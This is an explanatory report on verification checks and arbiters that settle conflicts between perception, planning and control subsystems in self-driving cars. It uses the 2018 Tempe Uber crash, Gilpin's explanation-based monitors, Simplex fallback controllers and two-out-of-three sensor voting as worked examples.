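# Resolving disagreements between AI subsystems through verification checks

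## Disagreement, arbiters and the four kinds of check

AI systems that act in the physical world usually consist of several subsystems, each of which produces its own output. A self-driving car, for example, has one subsystem that detects obstacles and another that plans a way around them. These outputs can conflict. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when its camera subsystem reports a clear lane, but its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, reports an object in the same lane 40 metres ahead. The car will cover that distance in two seconds at its current speed. Either the camera subsystem has failed to report a real danger (a miss), or the lidar subsystem has reported one that does not exist (a false alarm, or in some papers a ghost). The arbiter is the component that decides which output the car acts on, and verification checks are the tests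 it can run before deciding.

A driving system passes information along a chain. Perception turns raw sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning uses the list and the estimates to produce a trajectory, which is a planned path with a speed at each point. Control then converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) divides planning further, with one function that picks a behaviour, such as staying in lane or moving left, and another that computes a trajectory that avoids obstacles and stays within the vehicle's physical limits.

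Errors pass easily down this chain. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that if perception leaves a pedestrian out of the list, the later stages can reason flawlessly from a wrong picture of the vehicle's surroundings. The stages also work in different terms, which makes errors hard to catch. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, use the rule that a vehicle should stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian. Testing that rule involves how the system identifies a pedestrian from sensor signals, what it decides to do next, and how it carries out the decision. Engineers may be able to verify any one of these, but a claim about the whole vehicle has to cover all three.

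### Three kinds of conflict

The two subsystems in the opening example estimate the same thing differently, but their outputs only conflict if they refer to the same place and moment. A camera image a tenth of a second older than the lidar scan puts the car two metres further back, and a small error in sensor alignment can move an object from one lane to the next. An arbiter that doesn't check for these differences will treat timing or geometry errors as real disagreements.

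A plan can also assume something that contradicts the perception output. Suppose the object does appear in the list, but the planner still produces a trajectory that runs through the 40-metre point at full speed, perhaps because it used an older list. The list is a description, and the trajectory is an instruction that makes sense only if that description is false. They can't be averaged, because they aren't two estimates of the same thing.

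Finally, a subsystem can contradict its own recent output. Suppose the lidar subsystem reports a stationary object at 40 metres, nothing a tenth of a second later, when the object should be at 38 metres, and then an object at 36 metres. Solid objects do not disappear and reappear, so the arbiter can tell that at least one of the three reports is wrong without using data from another sensor. Consistent reports can still be wrong, however, because a detector that keeps making the same error never contradicts itself.

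### Four kinds of check

The literature has no standard list of checks for such conflicts. Leahy and colleagues sort verification by method into proof about the system itself, proof about a simplified model of it, and testing, often in simulation. Törngren and colleagues sort the conditions that a safety supervisor monitors into those about the state of the main driving software and those about the traffic scene. This report uses a working division into four kinds, based on what a check consults, so that it can compare a driving system with a theorem-proving system.

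A logical check tests whether outputs contradict each other or break a stated rule. The car's reports "the lane is clear" and "there is an object in the lane" fail because they cannot both be true. A full-speed trajectory through the object also fails if a rule forbids trajectories from entering space that perception marks as occupied. The check reveals the conflict but does not show which output to drop.

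A mathematical check is a calculation or proof that an output meets an exact condition. The obvious one here is stopping distance. A car with speed v, reaction time t and braking deceleration a needs vt + v²/2a metres to stop. At 20 metres per second, with half a second of reaction time and braking at 6 metres per second squared, that is 10 + 33, or about 43 metres. The object is 40 metres away. So if the lidar subsystem is right, the car can no longer stop before reaching it, and every further moment spent deciding raises the speed of impact.

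A consistency check compares an output with other sources or with the subsystem's own earlier outputs. The arbiter might check whether the radar has an echo at 40 metres, or whether the lidar object has come steadily closer over the last ten scans. Agreement is stronger evidence when the sources are more independent. Two cameras behind the same dirty windscreen will make many of the same errors. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several subsystems fail together.

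An empirical check gathers new evidence, by looking again, simulating, or asking a person. The car could slow down and take more scans from closer in, or send an image to a remote operator. This is the kind most likely to reveal what the object is, and it takes time that the car may not have. (Cost also governs the order in which a system can run its checks.)

Some logical and mathematical checks are called formal checks because a pass guarantees a precisely stated property, given certain assumptions. The statement of what counts as correct or safe is the specification. The formula above can establish the specification "the car can stop before the nearest reported object", but "the car drives sensibly" is too vague to be a specification. The guarantee holds only if the assumptions are true. On a wet road where the car brakes at only 3 metres per second squared, the formula gives a stopping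 distance of 77 metres, so a car that passed the check by assuming stronger braking, with the object 50 metres away, would hit it. The guarantee also doesn't cover unreported objects.

### Why confidence scores do not settle the matter

Comparing confidence scores would be much simpler. Many learned detectors attach a number between 0 and 1 to each output, and the arbiter could act on the output with the higher number. For example, if the camera subsystem gives 0.95 for a clear lane and the lidar subsystem gives 0.60 for an object, the arbiter would act on the camera's output.

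Those numbers are accurate only if each subsystem is well calibrated, meaning that about 95 in 100 of the outputs it scores at 0.95 turn out right. A subsystem that is well calibrated on sunny motorways may not be in fog. Attackers can also undermine calibration deliberately. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) note in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* that an attacker can change an input in ways people cannot see and cause a neural network to give a wrong output with very high confidence. Printed patches or objects placed in the scene can have the same effect.

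The scores may not be comparable either. The lidar subsystem's 0.60 might be its score for the cluster of points being a vehicle, but a cluster that is not a vehicle can still be an obstacle, such as a fallen crate. Many detectors score only the objects they find, so a missed object has no score. Even two calibrated, comparable scores would not be enough to decide what the car should do. A 95% chance of a clear lane leaves a 5% chance of a collision at 72 km/h, and whether that justifies hard braking depends on how close the lorry behind is.

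When a perception subsystem reports an object such as a pedestrian, Zheng and colleagues want it to accompany the label and number with the supporting evidence, the place and time for which the report holds, an estimate of uncertainty, and the conditions under which its reports are reliable. They also object to combining proofs, test results and field observations into one score, because they differ greatly in strength as evidence. In their scheme, a rise in uncertainty can still tighten the limits on what the learned part of the system may do. But a threshold that engineers have tuned by testing is still an empirical finding, however precise it looks.

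### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for an arbiter, the Simplex architecture, predates deep learning. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and his collaborators had introduced it by 1994 as a way to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. Sha gave the general argument for it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), where he questions the common belief that building software in several different ways makes it robust.

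Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, reproduces the reasoning as a formula. The probability that a program runs for a time t without failure is

R = e^(−kCt/E)

where C is the program's complexity, E the effort spent on developing it, and k a constant. Take a program with a 90% chance of getting through a mission. By the formula, a program a tenth as complex, built with the same effort, has a chance of about 99%. Divide the original effort among three equally complex versions and each drops to about 73%, which is why letting several versions vote does not automatically help. Sha chose the formula because it fits some plausible postulates, and nobody should read those percentages as measurements. The lesson he drew was to put a small, simple, dependable component in charge of the critical requirement and to let complex software do the rest.

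Simplex has three parts: a complex, capable controller that nobody has been able to verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module with a rule for switching between them. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes how they work together. Sensors feed a model of the machine and its surroundings. Each controller reads the model and computes a command, and the decision module forwards one of the two commands to the motors or brakes. It forwards the complex controller's command if the simple controller could still keep the machine safe afterwards, and the simple controller's command otherwise. Control can return to the complex controller once the machine has recovered.

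Safety depends mostly on the switching rule. In Crenshaw's example, a car 3 metres from a wall is safe at that instant, but if it is moving towards the wall at 3 metres per second, it will not be safe a second later. A rule that switches only at the limit therefore switches too late. The slides on Sha's paper describe a better boundary. Each physical limit, such as a maximum engine speed, rules out some of the system's possible states, and the states that break no limit form a many-sided region. Engineers look for the largest ellipsoid inside that region where the simple controller, starting from any state in the ellipsoid, keeps the system inside it and moves the system towards the target. They prove this with a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that falls while the simple controller is running. The decision module switches to the simple controller when the system reaches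 the edge of the ellipsoid, where the simple controller can still recover it.

This check is mathematical, and it is formal to the extent that the model of the machine is accurate. Where no precise model exists, as in many chemical plants, engineers may have to find the boundary by experiment, which weakens the guarantee.

A second limit of Simplex, in its original form, is that it settles conflicts over what to do but takes the description of the world as given. This matters for the camera and the lidar because both controllers read the same model of the world. If the object 40 metres ahead is missing from that model, both compute a command for an empty road, and the decision module has no reason to switch. Crenshaw describes the same limit in an early demonstration, where Simplex kept a rod balanced upright on a moving cart but could not have kept it upright if a sensor had been faulty.

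The architecture is now central to runtime assurance, which checks a system's outputs while it operates and overrides those that fail. In Zheng and colleagues' scheme, the unverified side may be an entire chain of learned perception, reasoning and planning. The verified side is a fallback, a simpler component or prepared action, such as emergency braking or driving at restricted speed, used when the preferred output fails its checks. The scheme also includes a milder intervention, shielding, which rejects or alters a single unsafe action and leaves the learned controller in charge.

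Nesti and colleagues built two such systems, which together show the current limits of the mathematics. For a balancing pendulum, they could use a Lyapunov boundary. No set of equations covered the possible dangers with a small rover carrying a camera and a lidar, so they used a safety envelope, which can cap speed and restrict distance to nearby obstacles. They report that the fallback prevented failures from the learned component in both systems, though the rover ran in a test area, where conditions are very different from traffic.

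All this assumes that the two sides do not fail together. Running copies of one program does not protect against a design fault that every copy shares, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. Even then, independence has to be proved. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that a Simplex layout does not establish it by itself, and that engineers still have to analyse shared sensors, power, processors, memory and timing.

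### What an arbiter can do

Simplex always accepts one of two outputs, but arbiters in general have more options. An arbiter can combine outputs, for instance by using the lidar to measure the object's distance and the camera to identify its type, or by keeping every obstacle that any sensor reports. With three or more sources, it can also take a vote. It can delay its decision to collect more evidence, though the vehicle travels two metres every tenth of a second. Or it can leave the conflict unresolved and choose a safe action, one that limits harm whichever subsystem is right.

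Detecting a conflict does not determine the right response. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects that a vehicle's brakes are weaker than they should be. The right response could be to brake earlier from then on, drive only in easier conditions, or not drive at all, and the monitor has no means of choosing. Törngren and colleagues asked in 2018 what a car should do when two independently designed channels disagree, and found little detail on this in the safety reports published by General Motors and Waymo. They rejected simply stopping the car where it is, because that can be dangerous in a tunnel or in the left lane of a motorway. Their supervisor must therefore also be able to steer to the side of the road, which requires working perception and planning of its own.

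## The 2018 Tempe crash and a rule-based arbiter tested on it

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a main road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own sensors and software, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at about 72 km/h and first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away. It could have stopped in less than half that distance. The software logged no sensor faults, but it had produced a series of contradictory outputs about her and had no good way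 to handle them.

### How labels became predicted paths

The car carried a lidar on the roof, eight radars and a ring of cameras. Software combined their data, tracked each object and labeled it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, the scheme for combining sensor data ranked some tracking methods above others and newer observations above older ones. The perception software therefore already contained a kind of arbiter, though one that did no testing.

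The software used an object's label to predict where the object would go. It gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane, and refined the prediction with the object's earlier positions (its tracking history). It gave an "other" object no goal, treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk also received no goal. The software could still predict a crossing from their measured speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians, but it never gave the woman that label.

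The most damaging design decision was to drop an object's tracking history whenever its label changed. The software then treated the object as if it had just appeared. The table follows the car's log.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary | None |
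| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other (lidar) | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to pass on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
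| 0.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel at 63 km/h |

The car did lose some speed before impact, but mainly because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

### The missing checks

At 5.2 seconds before impact, the car had two reports of the same object. The radar had already estimated its speed, but the lidar track had no history and the software assumed the object was standing still. A consistency check would have exposed this difference but might not have done much to resolve it, because radar measures motion towards or away from the car far better than motion across its path, and the woman was walking across it.

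Over the next two and a half seconds, the software needed a consistency check against its own earlier outputs. The woman moved steadily from the central reservation towards the car's lane, regardless of how the software labelled her. A list of her positions, even without labels, would have shown an object crossing the road from left to right, but the software discarded that list each time it changed her label.

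Each prediction was also easy to test. At the next reading, a stationary object should have been in the same place, and a vehicle driving up the left lane should have been further along it. The pedestrian was doing neither, so comparing each prediction with the next reading would have shown that both were wrong, without the software needing to work out what she was.

The changing labels also showed that something was wrong. Under the rule "an object does not turn from a vehicle into a bicycle", a logical check would have found that at least one label was false, so any path predicted from the labels deserved little weight. Uber's software instead treated the object as new when its label changed.

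The missing mathematical check is the stopping distance. Uber had limited the car's automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and its jerk, the rate at which braking can build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. Under those limits, a car at this speed takes 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and needs roughly 42 metres to stop. The recorded speeds imply that the car was still that far from the point of impact a little over two seconds before the crash. It could therefore still have stopped within its limits when the software first labelled the woman a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, but not half a second later. The log does not record when stopping in time became impossible under those limits. An arbiter that tracked the stopping distance could have calculated how long it could leave the conflict unresolved and still stop the car in time.

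At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified the woman as an "other" object partly in the lane and planned a trajectory to the right of her. She was walking from left to right, so the trajectory steered the car towards where she was going and was safe only if she stood still. It passed the software's own test for avoiding the object because the planner and predictor both assumed she was stationary. It would have failed a test that assumed she would keep moving as she had for the last four seconds.

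### Action suppression

The software did not place the object fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed harder braking, or a faster build-up of braking, than the limits allowed. In an emergency, the car was designed to hold off braking for one second while the software verified the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. Uber called this delay action suppression. It told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no need.

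That worry is reasonable, and looking again is a sensible empirical check, but during the one-second delay the car covered about 19 of the 22 metres it had left. It also gave the operator no alert when the delay began, although she was the main safeguard during it. The car could have started braking while it re-checked the hazard, then released the brakes if the hazard proved false.

The car's response after the one-second delay was a bigger problem than the delay itself, because it was weakest in the most dangerous cases. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the car would brake. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

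Suppression was only part of the problem. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that a car that began braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within the jerk limit of 5, would have hit the woman at about 56 km/h instead of 63. With the same maximum braking and the jerk limit of 20 that Uber adopted afterwards, the figure is about 37 km/h. But by then the car had already missed a bigger opportunity to slow down, because the system had dropped the tracking history and recognized the danger late. Suppression then used up most of the remaining time.

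### The operator and the disabled Volvo brakes

The software was one of several causes. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the console where it lay, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond.

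The NTSB also held Uber responsible for how it had used its operators. Each car had carried two people until autumn 2017, when Uber gave both jobs to one person. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. People are bad at watching for rare failures in an automatic system, and they get worse as the system gets more reliable, so a design that falls back on a person has to guard against this. The NTSB listed further contributing factors: the woman crossed outside a crosswalk with drugs in her blood that can impair judgement, and Arizona supervised self-driving tests too loosely.

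Volvo builds the XC90 with automatic emergency braking that detects pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for deciding which system had priority if both sent it a braking command. The second problem was the lack of an arbiter to resolve disagreements about how to brake.

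Volvo later simulated what its system would have done in 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. In those 17, the car did not have to stop, because slowing down gave her time to get clear. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates the system's performance. Thatcham Research, a British testing body, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or hit it much more slowly.

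Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with most of these faults corrected. The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had removed action suppression, and the car would now brake hard even if it could only reduce the impact. Volvo's braking stayed on, with an agreed order of priority between it and Uber's system. Uber replayed the crash with its new software and reported that the car would have recognised a pedestrian at 88 metres and started to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber was testing its own fix, and the replay combined several changes, so it does not show which mattered most. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms after removing action suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop.

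### Gilpin's architecture

Most of those repairs were specific to Uber's software. Leilani Gilpin, then a doctoral student at MIT, wanted a general method for resolving contradictions between subsystems. In *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, Gilpin (2020) argues that the parts of a complex machine should explain their outputs in a common language, so that an arbiter can compare reasons instead of confidence scores.

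Her model of a car has three subsystems. Vision labels objects in camera images, lidar measures their size, position and movement, and "tactics" covers braking, steering and power. The method has three steps.

First, it turns each subsystem's output into a qualitative description. The vision subsystem's output is already in words. Software has to reduce the lidar subsystem's cloud of points to statements such as "a large object is moving", and condense the tactics subsystem's log of mechanical signals to something like "moving fast, straight ahead".

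Each description then goes to what Gilpin calls a reasonableness monitor, which adds facts from a store of common knowledge and applies hand-written rules to them. For example, the monitor accepts a description of a person crossing the street but rejects one of a street light crossing it, because heavy inanimate objects do not move by themselves. It labels each description either "reasonable" or "unreasonable" and attaches its reasons as three-part statements, such as (object, moves, true). A description counts as unreasonable if no rule supports it, so the monitor is cautious but will reject true descriptions of things the rules don't cover.

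The third step belongs to the synthesizer, which is the arbiter. It works from a ranked list of priorities: passenger safety, then the passenger's sense of safety, comfort and efficiency. Gilpin implemented only the first. Simplified, her definition has two rules:

safe = (same speed and direction from one moment to the next) AND (no threat at either moment)

threat = moving AND near AND large

The synthesizer turns these rules into a goal tree by backward chaining, starting from the conclusion and working back to the facts that would establish it. To conclude that the passenger is safe, it must establish that the transition is smooth and that there are no threats. To rule out an object as a threat, it needs any one of three facts: the object is not moving, it is not near, or it is not large. These facts are simple enough to check against the subsystems' statements. If a branch of the tree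 is unsatisfied, the synthesizer can trace the failure to a particular object and the subsystem that reported it.

In the terms of this report, the monitors run logical and consistency checks on each subsystem separately, and the synthesizer runs a logical check across them. The rules are precise enough for a formal check, since a pass guarantees that no reported object is large, near and moving. But the specification leaves a lot out. Gilpin's definition never counts a stationary object as a threat, so a lorry parked across the lane passes. The first condition causes a different problem. Her rules describe speed only roughly, so gentle slowing may count as "the same speed", but an emergency stop would not. When there is a real danger ahead, the two parts of "safe" can conflict, and the ranked list doesn't resolve the conflict because both belong to its first item.

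### The simulated crash

Gilpin and her colleagues recreated the Tempe crash in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and ran the architecture on the resulting logs. Vision reported a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object in the same place. Its monitor found no connection between the three except their location, so it marked the output as unreasonable. Lidar reported a large moving object, which its monitor accepted. The tactics monitor also accepted its input, because the car had been going fast and straight for the last ten seconds.

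The synthesizer then worked through the goal tree. The object detected by lidar was moving, near and large, so the "no threat" branch failed. The synthesizer discounted vision, kept the lidar report, and advised the car to veer and slow down, adding that the car was going too fast to stop suddenly. *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, a shorter paper by Gilpin on the same design, reports repeating the simulation three times to make sure the results were consistent.

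The arbiter rightly used evidence from the vision subsystem even though that subsystem's output was unreasonable. The thesis describes the subsystem as confused but not corrupted. Its labels contradicted each other, but they all placed an object at that spot. Uber's software got nothing useful from the same kind of evidence.

However, the simulation is a weak test of whether the arbiter would have saved the woman. Gilpin worked from a preliminary NTSB report that described the changing labels without attributing them to a sensor, and she assigned them to vision by hand. The final timeline attributes every label after the first to lidar. So in the simulation the synthesizer trusted lidar, the subsystem whose labels kept changing in the real car. This doesn't refute the idea, because the lidar's raw measurements may have located a large object steadily while the labels changed. But the clear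 division between a confused sensor and a reliable one came from the simulation's set-up. CARLA also could not simulate a person walking with a bicycle, so Gilpin altered the lidar data by hand to match the bicycle's length.

The advice does not specify which way the car should veer, and in Tempe the software's actual plan to pass the woman on the right was a mistake. The remark about stopping comes from a rule of thumb about fast cars and sudden stops. The short paper sets the scene about six seconds before impact, when the real car had over 100 metres to stop and needed about 42, so braking would have been enough. The synthesizer could not determine this because the goal tree contains no stopping distance. It resolved which report to believe but did little to choose a safe trajectory.

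### The nuScenes test

For a larger test, Gilpin used nuScenes, a public collection of driving data from Boston and Singapore. People have checked its labels by hand, so it contains few mistakes, and she had to add some. In each frame (a single moment of a drive), she corrupted a random half of the objects. Some received a false label, drawn so that the overall mix of labels stayed the same, and others received a false size, with an error of up to two standard deviations, which is large enough to matter but still plausible. The task was to tell the corrupted objects from the uncorrupted ones. She averaged the results of ten runs over 18,538 annotations, each describing one object.

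| Setting | Correct | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer: report every subsystem error | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Always prefer one subsystem | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

A false positive here is an uncorrupted annotation that the system flagged, and a false negative is a corrupted one that it missed. Preferring one subsystem, which Gilpin picked arbitrarily, cut the false negatives by more than half but slightly increased the false positives. Only the safety priority, which gives extra weight to objects that count as threats, reduced both.

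This is evidence that ranking conflicts by danger helps to find errors, but the flags are less useful when errors are rare. The figures in each row add up to 100, so they are shares of all the annotations, half of which were corrupt. With the safety priority, the system therefore missed about 3% of the corrupted objects and wrongly flagged nearly 10% of the sound ones. If a working perception subsystem got one object in a hundred wrong, then out of 10,000 objects the system would catch about 97 of the 100 errors but also flag about 950 objects that were fine. If the car braked for each of these, it would have the same problem that led Uber to introduce action suppression.

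The errors also differed from those in Tempe, where both the labels and the tracking went wrong over a sequence of frames. Gilpin corrupted only single frames, because corrupting a sequence would have required careful tracking of objects over time, which she left out of the thesis. The errors she introduced were also artificial. She had hoped to use the mistakes of leading nuScenes detectors, but most were not open source and she found no suitable pretrained model. Artificial errors can be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and the experiment cannot show which. Gilpin notes that her system makes almost no errors if the false sizes are large enough, so the percentages depend partly on how much noise she chose to add.

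One of her examples shows that a system can find an error and still respond to it unsafely. She relabelled an adult pedestrian as a traffic cone. The system correctly flagged the "cone" as too tall, but then concluded that it should ignore objects detected to the right, where a real person was standing. It discarded the correct detection along with the false label. In the simulated crash, the lidar report kept the system from dismissing the object. Nothing did so here, and a vehicle that followed the explanation exactly would have ignored the pedestrian.

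### When both outputs are reasonable

The simulated crash was easy to arbitrate in one respect, because only one of the conflicting subsystems gave an unreasonable output. Gilpin acknowledges that more than one output may be plausible and have a convincing explanation, and that the architecture then has no direct way to choose. For example, a camera that reports a clear lane and a lidar that reports an object in it could both pass their monitors. With more sources, an arbiter may be able to find the faulty one by seeing which cross-checks fail, but Gilpin's synthesizer relies on reasons and priorities.

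She proposes simulating the alternatives, though she did not test this. The arbiter would take each set of premises it might accept, work out what would happen if the car acted on it, and check for dangers such as a collision with an object of unknown mass. Premises that led to danger would lose support. If no set was clearly right, the car would act on the one with the "least bad" consequences.

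Tempe at 2.5 seconds shows how this could work. One premise is that a cyclist is riding along the next lane, and another is that someone is crossing the road. If the car keeps its speed, it passes safely under the first premise and hits a person under the second. If it brakes, it loses a few seconds under the first and probably avoids the person under the second. Braking is the better choice whichever premise is true, and the arbiter doesn't have to find out. (Braking isn't always the harmless option, of course, and later cases from Cruise and Waymo include cautious actions that did harm.)

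For this to work, the simulation must test each action against the premises that the action does not assume. A plan that assumes a clear lane will always do well in a simulation where the lane is clear, so simulating each plan only under its own premise would reveal nothing. The true premise must also be among those the arbiter tests, which is harder to ensure. Gilpin accepts that no system can simulate everything, and she would start with the scenarios that the available explanations support best. Uber's software produced three explanations, which were a stationary object, a vehicle in the left lane and a bicycle in the left lane, but none was a person crossing the road. An arbiter that simulated only those three would have let the car drive on until the last second and a half.

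The method is also limited because someone has to know the machine's structure, write the rules for every monitor and set the priorities by hand. Gilpin hoped that a system could eventually learn some of this from experience, with a person checking what it had learned. In an earlier experiment with a small robot car, a related program turned repeated errors into new rules. She warns that a car that has often seen emergency vehicles drive through red lights could wrongly learn that it may do so too.

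Gilpin, Vishnu Penubarthi and Lalana Kagal present the same architecture of subsystem reasons, synthesizer and priorities in a conference version of the work, *Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). Gilpin also wrote two papers in 2021 on testing such systems, one on anticipatory thinking as a challenge for self-driving cars and another, with Gregory Falco, on stress tests for autonomous systems. This work addresses the lack, noted in the thesis, of a public data set containing real failures across several subsystems at once.

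More recent work by other researchers explains failures without making the explanation part of an arbiter. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal theory of which events actually caused an outcome, previously applied only to simpler systems such as image classifiers. It gives two algorithms, one that favours the best explanation and one that favours speed, and tests them on a car that a neural network steers away from collisions. The method starts from a failure that has already happened, so it could not have chosen between the Tempe car's outputs in time. It is better suited to determining whether the dropped tracking history, the missing crossing prediction or the suppressed braking made the difference, which Uber's replay left open.

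## Sensor channels that vote: Mobileye and the BMW Personal Pilot

Gilpin's arbiter had no direct way to choose between two outputs that both look reasonable. Engineers often handle this by adding a third source and going with the majority. In a car, each source is usually a channel, which is one type of sensor and the software that interprets it. An arbiter that counts votes from camera, radar and lidar channels doesn't need common-sense rules or explanations, but it does need a question the channels can vote on, and channels that rarely make the same mistake at the same time.

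### The arithmetic of a vote

Each of the three channels outputs yes or no on whether the car must brake, and the arbiter brakes if at least two output yes. This consistency check is called two-out-of-three voting. With it, a single faulty channel can neither stop the car from braking nor make it brake.

Suppose there is a real danger ahead, each channel misses it with probability p, and the misses are independent. The vote fails if two or three channels miss. Exactly two miss with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any one of the three can be the channel that still sees the danger. All three miss with probability p³. Adding these gives

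3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If each channel misses one danger in 10,000 (p = 0.0001), the vote misses about 3 in 100 million, a rate more than 3,000 times lower than a single channel's. The same formula applies to false alarms, with p as the chance that a channel reports a danger when there is none.

A car with only two channels can brake if either detects danger, or only if both do. The table assumes that errors are independent and that every channel has a rate of 1 in 10,000 for both missed dangers and false alarms.

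| Rule | Dangers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Brake if either of two sees danger | 1 in 100 million | 2 in 10,000 |
| Brake only if both of two see danger | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Brake if two of three see danger | 3 in 100 million | 3 in 100 million |

Braking whenever either of two channels detects a danger misses even fewer dangers than the vote does, and it needs one fewer sensor. But it doubles the false alarms of a single channel, and because the car has nothing to brake for nearly all the time, those false alarms would greatly outnumber the dangers it caught. Uber added action suppression out of the same concern. The third channel mainly serves to reduce false alarms while keeping misses rare.

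### When channels fail together

If 1% of each channel's misses come from a cause that makes all three miss at once, the chance of such a joint miss is 1% of 1 in 10,000, or 1 in a million. That is about 33 times the 3 in 100 million from independent misses, so the shared cause accounts for nearly all the remaining risk. Adding a fourth and fifth channel with the same weakness would not make a joint miss less likely.

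The simple formula is accurate only if a tiny fraction of misses are shared. With these numbers, shared and independent causes contribute equally when just 0.03% of misses (3 in 10,000) are shared. An engineer would have to study an enormous number of misses to show that the figure is that low, and good channels produce few.

Some shared causes are faults in the equipment. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines it, and calibration faults that shift the position of everything a sensor reports while the sensor still appears healthy. *SafeDSE* (2026) separates random hardware faults, which a copy of the channel on another processor can survive, from systematic faults such as design errors, which call for a channel built in a different way.

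Others come from the scene. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the safety case for a BMW system, gives stationary objects as an example. Radar and lidar software can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background, so both may miss the same stopped car even though the sensors work on different physical principles.

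The channels can fail together even without sharing a fault. Suppose 1% of dangers arise in heavy spray, where each channel misses 1 in 200, and that elsewhere each misses about 1 in 20,000. Each channel's average miss rate is still 1 in 10,000. If the misses are independent within each kind of weather, the vote fails about 75 times in 100 million dangers. This is 25 times the figure from the simple formula, because the spray makes all the channels worse at the same time. The increase can't be detected from the three average miss rates alone.

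### Mobileye's argument for less test driving

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance chips and software, used voting to address a testing problem. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) started from a rate of about one fatal accident per million hours of human driving. They argued that the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer, and set a target of one dangerous sensing mistake per billion hours. Testing a complete sensing system against that target without further assumptions takes more than a billion hours of driving data, the amount 3.3 million cars would record in a year.

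Their alternative is to build three subsystems separately, each on a different technology. Each one decides whether the current situation is dangerous, as defined by Mobileye's safe-distance formula, and the majority wins. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p in an hour, the paper proves that the majority misses one with probability at most 3cp². If each also raises false alarms with probability at most p, the bound for both kinds of error together is 6cp². The probability that two subsystems err together is at most c times the product of their separate error rates, so c can be 1 if their errors are independent and must be larger if they tend to err together.

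With c = 1, the bound meets the target when each subsystem makes one mistake of each kind in about 77,000 hours. Engineers can therefore test each subsystem separately on roughly 100,000 hours of data instead of a billion.

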